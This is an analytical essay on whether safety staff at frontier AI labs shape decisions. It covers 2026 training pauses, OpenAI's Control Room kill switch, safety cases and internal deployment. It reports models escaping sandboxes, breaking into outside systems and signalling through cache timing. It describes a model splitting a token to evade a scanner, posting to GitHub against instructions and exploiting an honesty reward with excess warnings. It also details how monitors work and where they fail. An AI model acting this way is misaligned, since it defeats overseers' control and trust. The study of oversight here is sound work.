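Some critics think that safety staff, whatever they demand, make the company look respectable without changing any of the decisions that matter. Remmelt Ellen made this case in early 2024 in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. He argued that seeming serious about safety makes it easier for a company to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers, and that safety techniques help it build more useful products. He also argued that managers can order safety researchers onto other work, and that long hours among well-paid colleagues make it hard for those researchers to keep perspective.

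Joe Rogero works on communications at MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI. In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), he argued that safety-minded staff have little professional capital and must ration it to keep their positions. He thought that nobody joining a company then could meaningfully slow the development of superhuman AI from inside it.

Safety staff do net harm in this way only if the company benefits from looking safe and the staff can't change important decisions. Their technical work also has to speed up AI by more than it reduces the danger, and the world would have to be better off if they worked somewhere else.

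*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) responds to most of this. Carlsmith wrote it when he left a grant-making organisation to help design the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and thought that no company had an adequate plan. But he judged Anthropic more likely to do good than harm, because a frontier company is unusually well placed to study alarming behaviour in new models, publish what it finds, set an example for other companies and support sensible regulation. He was wary of expecting Anthropic to do these things at a heavy commercial cost.

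Carlsmith also separated the company's effect from his own. He accepted that someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect, as a first approximation, to add to the harm, but he thought a particular person's work could still outweigh this. He conceded part of the concern about respectability, since joining would signal some endorsement of Anthropic. He dealt with this by stating publicly how far the endorsement went. He also agreed with the company beforehand that he would need its approval only for writing about his own work there. This works well for a philosopher with an established readership. Most engineers who join a safety team don't publish a long essay about their reservations, so outsiders see only that the team has grown.

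A commenter objected that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of working against the companies, for instance by lobbying for an international treaty, but he had discussed it in part. He wanted enforceable limits on AI development but thought the world also needed to learn how to make advanced systems safe, and he wasn't convinced that it's always better to campaign for limits from outside the companies.

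80,000 Hours, which substantially revised its guide in August 2024, answers the critics by distinguishing between jobs. It thinks some roles in safety, security and governance are among the best available for reducing risk. It accepts that the great majority of jobs at these companies mainly speed up AI, and suggests as a rule of thumb that people avoid work where this is a primary effect. It guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall, even when it also helps the field advance. But it says that hoping to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there. This concedes quite a lot to Rogero, because 80,000 Hours is defending safety jobs for what staff build and discover, and treating any influence over executives as a bonus.

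The record of a particular decision can show what executives intended before staff intervened and what they did afterwards, so such records could settle whether staff change important decisions. General claims are much less useful. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and that OpenAI responded with "meaningful clarifications and commitments", but it doesn't say what these were. Its other two examples from OpenAI are people known for what they did after leaving, so they are weak support for staying.

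The effect of staff pressure in 2026 is also hard to judge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. She attributes later pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to the growing concern. She may be right, but the companies' models had also just broken into other organisations' systems, which might have led to pauses without any letter.

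One could measure whether a company benefits from looking safe by asking recruits why they joined or officials whom they trust. Ellen's claim is plausible, but he offered no such figures. There is some evidence that safety staff can take respectability away. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's account while staying in his job. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A determined critic could answer that such candour makes Anthropic look even more trustworthy.

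The critics' claims about respectability and powerlessness are also in tension. If a company benefits from having safety staff, it has a reason to make concessions to keep them, which gives the staff some of the bargaining power that Shlegeris described. They can use it only if they are willing to leave and can afford to. Carlsmith planned his finances so that he could comfortably leave and bear a fall in the value of his Anthropic shares. Employees whose plans depend on their shares have less bargaining power, and executives probably know this.

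The two sides largely agree that safety research speeds up AI. Nanda told Wiblin that safety work with no benefit to capabilities is probably bad safety work, because its purpose is to make models do what people want. They disagree about whether the added safety is worth the added speed. No experiment can settle this, because we can't observe what would have happened without the safety teams. Replying to Ellen, one commenter predicted that less careful people would take the jobs and that the companies would still advertise their concern for safety, though a little less convincingly. Ellen was thinking about a whole community refusing to work there, which might have an effect that one person's refusal wouldn't. Even perfect forecasts wouldn't settle the moral question of whether someone should join a project they think may kill everyone in order to make that outcome somewhat less likely.

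An employee can check whether the claim that staff are powerless holds in their own case. Before a decision, they can write down what the company seems likely to do if nobody intervenes. Afterwards, they can compare this with what it did and ask the person who approved the decision which evidence mattered. A year of such notes is a small sample, but if a safety team's advice never changes what the company was going to do, its members have good reason to think the claim is true of them.

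## Starting, stopping and resuming training

An AI company can stop one training run, pause every run of a certain kind, or delay its next large run. OpenAI and Anthropic did all of these in 2026. An engineer on call may be able to stop a single run within minutes. A wider pause or a delay to the next large run disrupts budgets and release dates, so executives almost certainly have to approve it. But they depend on staff to tell them what went wrong and whether the fixes work.

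The table lists the main cases. The companies usually announced these decisions without saying who made them, and it is hard to tell from public accounts whether either board took part.

| 2026 | What happened | How long | Who decided, as far as anyone outside knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic went back to an earlier version of Mythos Preview during reinforcement learning | Three days of training lost | Anthropic, no name given |
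| April | Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month | Anthropic, no name given |
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning of models meant for deployment | Two weeks | OpenAI, no name given |
| August | OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | OpenAI; Altman explained the reason |
| August | Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Anthropic, no name given |
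| September | OpenAI stopped one run after a model reached the internet | Not known | Staff, by hand |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI, no name given |
| November | Anthropic put off pre-training its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic; Amodei announced it |

### Stopping a single run

During Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning in February, Anthropic noticed that the model was addressing comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. The model had also learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling up warnings and qualifications. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), Anthropic went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from three days earlier and changed the training environment (the task and the program that scores it) before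 continuing.

Anthropic lost only about three days of training to this stop, and staff could watch for the behaviour to return. The decision probably didn't need the chief executive, although it isn't clear from the published accounts who noticed the problem or who approved going back.

In a more urgent case in September, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor, another AI model that watches what the model in training does, raised the alert, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. By OpenAI's timeline, a person acknowledged the alert, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to September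 2, but The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives September 20, which fits better with an 11-day pause that ended on October 1.

The monitor worked, but people responded slowly. Acknowledging an alert only records that someone has seen it. OpenAI's August practice gave teams 30 minutes to establish that an alert was false, and the September stop took about five times as long. Perhaps the rule didn't cover this kind of alert, or the people on call weren't sure enough to interrupt an expensive run. A clearer instruction and a few practice drills might have saved two hours, and a mid-level engineer could have organised both.

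The time needed to stop a run is the sum of three delays:

$$T_{\text{stop}} = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{enforce}}$$

Control Room, the system OpenAI introduced on November 9, cuts the enforcement delay to at most 35 seconds. OpenAI says it wants to reduce this to zero, but that would save little time if a person still took two hours to decide. Control Room also lets the monitor end a job without waiting for a person, which saves much more time.

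Before starting a job, a researcher must get an identification number for it from Control Room. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a researcher or a monitoring system has ended the job, the engine refuses the request. The 35-second delay occurs because the engine relies on stored permissions for a short time, which helps the system handle the huge number of requests. The rest of the job's program may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, but it can't get any more output from the model.

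OpenAI put the switch in the inference engine rather than in research code. Many teams write and keep changing research code, so one of them could easily break the switch without noticing. The inference engine has fewer and more uniform paths to protect. Raj adds that the system is "fail-closed", meaning that every request is refused if Control Room itself goes down. In November this applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system.

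Control Room probably can't stop a pre-training run, so stopping one would require another switch. It blocks requests for model output, which reinforcement learning needs for every attempt at a task but pre-training doesn't.

OpenAI also hasn't published figures on how often anyone has used Control Room or how many of the stops were false alarms, and CIOL notes that there are no independent test results. False alarms matter because they determine how willing a company is to let a monitor act alone. Suppose a needless stop costs $C$ and stopping a real escape prevents harm worth $H$. If the probability that an alert is real is $p$, stopping is worthwhile when

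$$pH > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If a needless stop cost $20,000 and an escape cost $20 million (both figures are invented), the monitor should end the job whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 0.1%. Almost all stops near that threshold would be false alarms, and researchers would complain, so the engineer who sets it has to be able to defend it to them. Lowering $C$, the cost of a needless stop, also helps because it justifies a more sensitive monitor. Control Room lowers it somewhat, because it can end one job without interrupting everyone else's.

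### Pausing a class of runs

The largest incident of the year happened in July, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of AI agents that had reduced safeguards and were supposed to have no internet access. The agents exploited weaknesses in shared research systems, set up unauthorised ways of communicating and broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's investigation, as summarised in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated this way and about 700 took part in the break-in.

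Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This suggests that nobody at OpenAI was watching the agents closely enough to stop the intrusion while it was happening. OpenAI later concluded that it shouldn't rely only on sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to isolate a program from everything else, to contain highly capable models.

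On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On August 21 Heath (2026) reported in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that Altman said this was because the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI restarted the run on August 28. Altman's phrase doesn't show what the researchers had found, but if their results were the reason for the hold, they probably also had some influence on when it ended.

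OpenAI's staff had a little over three weeks between that restart and the incident of September 20. In that time the new monitoring caught the model that reached the internet, but containment was still inadequate. OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models.

Anthropic's pause was more selective. On July 30 the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. A third party's misconfiguration had given the models internet access. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) explains that the models were misled because they had been told they had no internet access and, in some cases, because a real website had the same name as the invented target.

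Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence against its first assumption. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better sandboxes would not correct either fault, so the company had reason to examine its training as well as its tests.

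Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused training in the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By August 31 most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still on hold, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A company can pause selectively only if somebody has sorted the environments by risk. The people who sort them therefore have more power than their job titles suggest, because executives are unlikely to inspect environments one at a time.

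In the spring, Anthropic had been creating environments faster than its tools could check them, and warnings that needed human attention were piling up. For about a month from April, it froze changes to the environments it used to train production models, and it rebuilt much of the review process. More than 10% of the environments turned out to have some fault. Xataka reports that human reviewers had dismissed some real problems as false alarms.

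Anthropic then tested how much such faults could matter by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that had allowed reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task as intended. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems, change its own reward and avoid monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models showed comparable behaviour.

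The experiment is good evidence that heavy exposure to faulty environments can make a model dangerous. It doesn't establish how much harm a normal mixture would do, in which perhaps one environment in ten is faulty, and Anthropic says that reward hacking is only one cause of misalignment. But it gives environment reviewers a strong argument for more time, whereas before the experiment a colleague could dismiss a faulty scoring program as a minor waste of compute.

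Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the August pauses to the employees' July letter. The April freeze is a clearer test of whether technical staff can slow training, because it came before both the letter and the July break-ins, and the evidence for it came from the company's own checks.

### Who judged that training could resume

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 29, two days before it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they have three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. A safety case built on them would be an argument that the training doesn't teach the model to misbehave, that the model couldn't do much if it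 did misbehave, and that somebody would notice in time to stop it.

For alignment training, OpenAI recommends that people and AI agents check the training data, and that scoring programs penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training could reward reasoning that merely looks harmless, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence. Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it's being tested, and set thresholds that block progress.

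OpenAI recommends testing containment by using checkpoints from the training run to attack the sandboxes. This is sensible because a sandbox that holds an older model may not hold the one now in training. It also recommends live monitoring that misses few real problems, even if it raises more false alarms. A serious alert should page someone and pause the run automatically. OpenAI also wants to store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can later alter, so that investigators can trust them.

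A safety case has to show that these protections don't all fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of escaping its sandbox during a run, and that the monitor misses 5% of escapes. The chance of an escape that nobody notices is then

$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$$

or 0.05%. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitor would miss half of the escapes that actually succeed, the chance rises to 0.5%, ten times as high. A reviewer who asks only how well the monitor performs on ordinary misbehaviour could miss this, so tests should include models that try to escape and hide at the same time.

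OpenAI ran tests of roughly this kind during the pause, setting teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services, and they used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. In one experiment, agents in isolated environments exchanged information through the timing of a processor's memory cache, without any network connection.

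OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also took frontier training off the live internet, so the models now practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a route that took effort to exploit, or one that the monitors could see.

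OpenAI's staff wrote the guidelines, supplied the tests and decided that the repairs were good enough. If the company followed its Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designated made the final decision, but the published accounts don't confirm this. The guidelines also don't settle which missing evidence should keep training paused. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it could not yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

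On October 22, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. The next day, OpenAI announced that training had resumed three weeks earlier. METR and Redwood may have told OpenAI about the vulnerabilities before publishing, but the public could not compare their findings with the company's reasons until three weeks after the decision. An employee drafting the next set of conditions could propose that an outside assessor report before training restarts, which would take some time but make the company's judgement easier to trust.

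A good argument for leaving the decision to restart inside the company is that staff know the systems best, and an 11-day pause leaves an outsider little time to learn them. But the people closest to the repairs may also be the most eager to get back to work. A useful compromise would be to write the restart conditions on the first day of a pause, before anyone knows which will be hard to meet. OpenAI may have done this in September, but outsiders can't tell because of the timing of its post.

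### Delaying the next large run

Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures, but it removed this promise from Version 3 in February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

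The condition about a significant lead is hard to apply because Anthropic knows its own unreleased models but has to guess at everyone else's. The staff who estimate the gap may therefore determine whether the company considers itself bound to wait. A rule like this also has little force when the race is closest, because if two companies that follow it are level, neither has a significant lead and neither has to delay, however worried both are.

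A company can delay training even when its policy doesn't require it. Anthropic decided in the autumn to move pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei announced this on November 30 and said the company wanted to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He wanted to use the time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

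Anthropic delayed without waiting for its rivals, which seems to conflict with its argument from February. The two could be consistent if six weeks is short enough to keep Anthropic near the front. Amodei rejects a longer halt. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first, and argues for going slowly enough to do it safely. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

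*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects to this promise because Amodei doesn't explain why he expects Anthropic to recognise that point and then act on it. The criticism is fair, because a promise to stop once the company believes something is only as reliable as the process that would lead it to that belief, and staff would be a large part of that process. They could make the promise more useful by asking executives now which test results would show that the point had been reached.

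The blog Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic can check it. Anthropic never published the original start date, outsiders won't see pre-training begin, and the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough. In June the blog also dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down, which, unlike the new delay, applied only if every rival did the same.

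Tech Trenches itself supplies a partial reply to this. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on October 26, said that the company had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blog accepts that some delay really took place. The filing also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei's essay, which weakens the suspicion that the company invented it for the essay.

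Legal liability supports the claim that Anthropic chose to delay a run better than it supports the company's stated reason. A court could check the choice against planning documents and orders for computing time, but would have more trouble judging whether the reason was sincere. The prospectus, as Tech Trenches describes it, mentions theft, while the essay adds alignment. Anthropic may have decided later to use the time for alignment too, or a risk disclosure to investors may not have needed that detail. The reference to theft suggests that security staff supplied at least some of the evidence for waiting.

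Embedded evaluators could verify a delay better than a court could. METR has already learned when Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, so it could presumably confirm when the next pre-training run begins. That depends on how much Anthropic lets evaluators see, and thezvi complains that the companies haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised. An employee who wants the delay to be believable could ask executives to let an evaluator publish the run's start date.

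The delay also applies only to pre-training a new base model, so Anthropic can keep improving its existing base models through reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's data as showing that almost all of that company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pre-training. A six-week delay in pre-training might therefore slow Anthropic by much less than six weeks.

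Investors didn't seem worried. Heath had guessed that the market would have reacted strongly to the August pause if OpenAI had been publicly traded. Anthropic was, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares at the end of that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But it makes it harder for an executive to argue that a delay of this size will hurt the share price.

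### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that common standards would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called on September 6 for "extreme caution" and for voluntary slowdowns until the companies shared safety standards. On November 22 he proposed that developers agree on a limit for their models' capabilities and stay below it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then agree on the next limit and milestone.

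Pachocki wants to base the limits on perplexity and other measurements. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of $-\ln p_i$ over the fragments of a test text. The table lists the values OpenAI disclosed, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and the perplexity each corresponds to if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
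|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 holds a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 benefits from reasoning step by step |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | New abilities, which OpenAI can't yet identify |

The whole range looks small. At 0.99, the model gives the correct next fragment a probability of about 37% (as a geometric mean), and at 0.70 it gives about 50%. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which value. He worries that AI could soon find simple ideas that deep learning researchers have overlooked for years, as it has in mathematics. This could bring rapid advances in pre-training "as soon as 2027", faster than monitoring could improve.

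A limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be practical for the people who run training. They measure perplexity throughout pre-training and can often forecast its final value from smaller runs. A company could therefore estimate before a run whether the model was likely to cross the limit, and could stop the run if perplexity fell faster than expected. Most dangerous-capability tests, by contrast, are useful only once there is a fairly capable model to test.

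But companies would find it hard to compare their numbers. Each splits text into fragments in its own way, and this alone can change the result. Suppose two models find the same passage equally predictable, with values of $-\ln p_i$ that add up to 80 over the whole passage. One company splits the passage into 100 fragments and the other into 88. They report

$$\frac{80}{100} = 0.80 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{80}{88} \approx 0.91$$

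On OpenAI's scale, this is the difference between GPT-4 and a model with transformative abilities, though the two models in the example predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters would solve this problem, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of their models had seen in training. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so nobody outside can reproduce them.

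Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pre-training. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were almost three years apart. OpenAI could have developed its reasoning models without crossing a limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, so he wants other measurements too, but every additional test gives the companies something else to disagree about. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, still thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than the amount of compute, because companies are learning to get more from the same chips.

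Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer idea of OpenAI's progress, a drawback Pachocki accepted. It could also help Anthropic apply its own policy, because Anthropic must know how far its rivals have progressed to judge whether it has a significant lead. If every developer published comparable figures, each would be less likely to race because it had misjudged the others' progress.

None of this binds any company yet. Altman backed the proposal, and eight days later he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for industry-wide limits. Their post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit would have to agree to the same measurements and restrictions. Pachocki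 won the chief executive's support, but he is so senior that this tells us little about what a mid-level researcher could achieve.

Staff have a better chance of influencing the milestone. Pachocki gave only an example, a successor to today's monitors that read a model's reasoning, and did not say how to measure success or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Somebody has to turn "reliably" into a test, for example by planting known cases of misbehaviour and counting how many the monitor catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. A researcher who has a good test ready before the companies negotiate could affect when all of them are allowed to start their next large runs. Once the companies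 have signed an agreement, staff at any one of them will find the test much harder to change.

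## Using a new model inside the company

After a training run ends, the company has to decide whether its own staff may use the new model, and for what. This decision matters even though it involves far fewer users than a release, because staff may give the model access that no customer would ever have, and some of them will use it to build its successor. If something goes wrong, very few outsiders would be able to notice.

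### Why internal use can matter more than release

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the models that companies sell with the ones their staff use. Customers usually get a model that refuses harmful requests, with added filters and an interface that records and limits its use. Researchers inside the company often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite the model's standing instructions, and can make it act harmfully either on purpose or by writing them badly.

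An internal model can also call on other AI systems and change code that those systems depend on. Kwon and Casper conclude that no single check, such as a request filter or a periodic audit, covers the combined risk. This makes evaluation difficult, because a model tested on its own in a closed environment is quite different from the system that staff will use.

Stix and colleagues were particularly worried in April 2025 about scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A company might unknowingly put such a model to work on AI research, and might even use it in place of safety researchers. The model could then gain access and computing power through its ordinary duties. They also feared that very fast internal research could give one company, unnoticed, enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. In the 2026 incidents, models got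 round their restrictions to finish a task, which is worrying but falls well short of pursuing a hidden long-term plan.

Commercial pressure could make these dangers worse. If AI can do AI research, the leading company can use its lead to get further ahead, so it has a reason to sell less and keep its best models to itself. Stix and colleagues thought companies might never release some models. Companies have kept selling strong models since then, though Anthropic's staff had Mythos for months before most customers did.

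Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 enacted or proposed laws and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover internal use. But Kwon and Casper looked at four sets of rules, from the European Union, California, New York and a US federal bill, and found it unclear in many cases whether they apply to internal use. Companies also assess a model at fixed moments, while an internal model may change continuously because no customer depends on a stable version. Even where the law requires companies to report on internal use, regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist, so they lack the information they need to decide what to ask for.

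Staff can address the fixed assessments without waiting for legislation. A team could decide in advance which changes to an internal model, such as new tools or another round of training, require new tests.

A few outside organizations can now examine how AI companies use their models internally. Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture as embedded evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). OpenAI's four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and their first assessments cover models in training and internal use. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI. Among other things, they will check whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

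According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An employee who wants to help an assessor will therefore probably achieve more by pointing to a log or test result within the agreed access than by describing what happened, because the assessor can check the record and publish the finding.

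### The choices inside the decision

After a model is approved for internal use, somebody still has to choose who gets it and what it can access, and those choices may affect the risk as much as the approval does. The last column of the table is inference, because companies publish some information about who approves internal use but little about who sets these details.

| Choice | Range of options | Who plausibly sets it |
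|---|---|---|
| Which teams get access | One research group, several teams or the whole company | Team leads for the first users; executives for the whole company |
| What permissions the model has | Reading code, changing it, starting training runs, reaching the internet | Infrastructure and security engineers, within company policy |
| What the system logs | Single actions, or whole sessions with the model's reasoning | Engineers who build the internal tools |
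| Who reads the logs | The user, an automated monitor, an on-call team | The lead of the monitoring team |
| Which tests come first | The existing tests, or new ones based on recent failures | Evaluators propose them; reviewers accept them or ask for more |

The inference rests mainly on the number of settings involved. A large company has many internal tools and teams, and each combination needs its own settings, so executives can't plausibly review them all. They could still intervene in any individual setting, and are most likely to do so when a restriction slows an important project.

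Stix and colleagues wanted companies to make these choices more formal. They recommended levels of access based on what each person needs, and perhaps on security clearance. An Internal Deployment Team would supervise everyday use, under an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. Before internal use began, staff would write a system card for selected employees and government agencies. Under this system, an engineer would have less freedom to set permissions alone but could more easily refuse a colleague who asked for an exception.

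### How OpenAI suspended and restored one model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which most of these choices mattered. The model could work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored its actions. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around the block.

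In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's rules ask participants to submit results on the public site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's rules. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published its work on GitHub.

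OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was evaluating on the same benchmark. So a research result from a model that OpenAI had kept internal reached a competitor's model. The result was harmless, but something the company badly wanted to keep secret could have leaked the same way.

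In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions that it wasn't allowed to see, and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a secret string that gives access to a system. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces that its program rejoined when it ran, so the scanner never saw the whole string. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Anyone who read the session would have understood what it was doing, but a check on each separate action could miss it.

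OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- Staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests.
- They trained the model further, partly because it had become worse at remembering its instructions as sessions got longer.
- They built a monitor that examines a whole session and can pause it.
- They gave users better ways to see what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the earlier ones had. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access.

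This is only modest evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI gives no catch rate, and the situations came from the kind of failure that the safeguards were meant to fix. The model also doesn't always act the same way in the same situation, so a replay without incident may have been luck.

The severity ratings are debatable too. In one incident OpenAI rated low-severity, the model logged in to other running machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop, which did no damage because the command timed out. Both incidents are minor if the scale measures harm done, but they look more serious if it measures what the model tried to do. If the ratings helped to decide whether access could return, whoever wrote the scale influenced that decision, perhaps without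 attending the meeting where it was made.

OpenAI attributes both the pause and the return to "we", and names no person or committee. It hasn't made public whether the case went through the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive, as the Preparedness Framework would suggest. Researchers using the model or engineers monitoring it probably noticed the behaviour first, but that is also inference.

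Ordinary staff clearly do have one power, which is to restart a session that the monitor has paused. The monitor alerts the user, who can examine what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false. This is quick and often sensible, because the user knows the task best. But the user also wants the task finished, and after many false alarms may approve a restart without reading much. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt people less, which should help.

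A team lead could have a second person read certain alerts, or at least count how often users restart a paused session and how often that decision turns out to be wrong. In August, OpenAI described sending alerts about critical security boundaries to on-call teams, which means the user doesn't decide some of the worst cases.

In its July 20 account, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. The next day it announced the Hugging Face break-in. Both statements can be true, because the break-in took place during a security test and not in everyday use. But a company that improves its monitoring of everyday internal use still has to protect its tests, where it may have removed safeguards on purpose.

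Anthropic has restricted internal use as well. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that the company "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" and limited the model's use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. The word "full" suggests that some people kept using it. If so, the company had to decide who could use the model and for which tasks, and team leads probably had a lot of influence over both.

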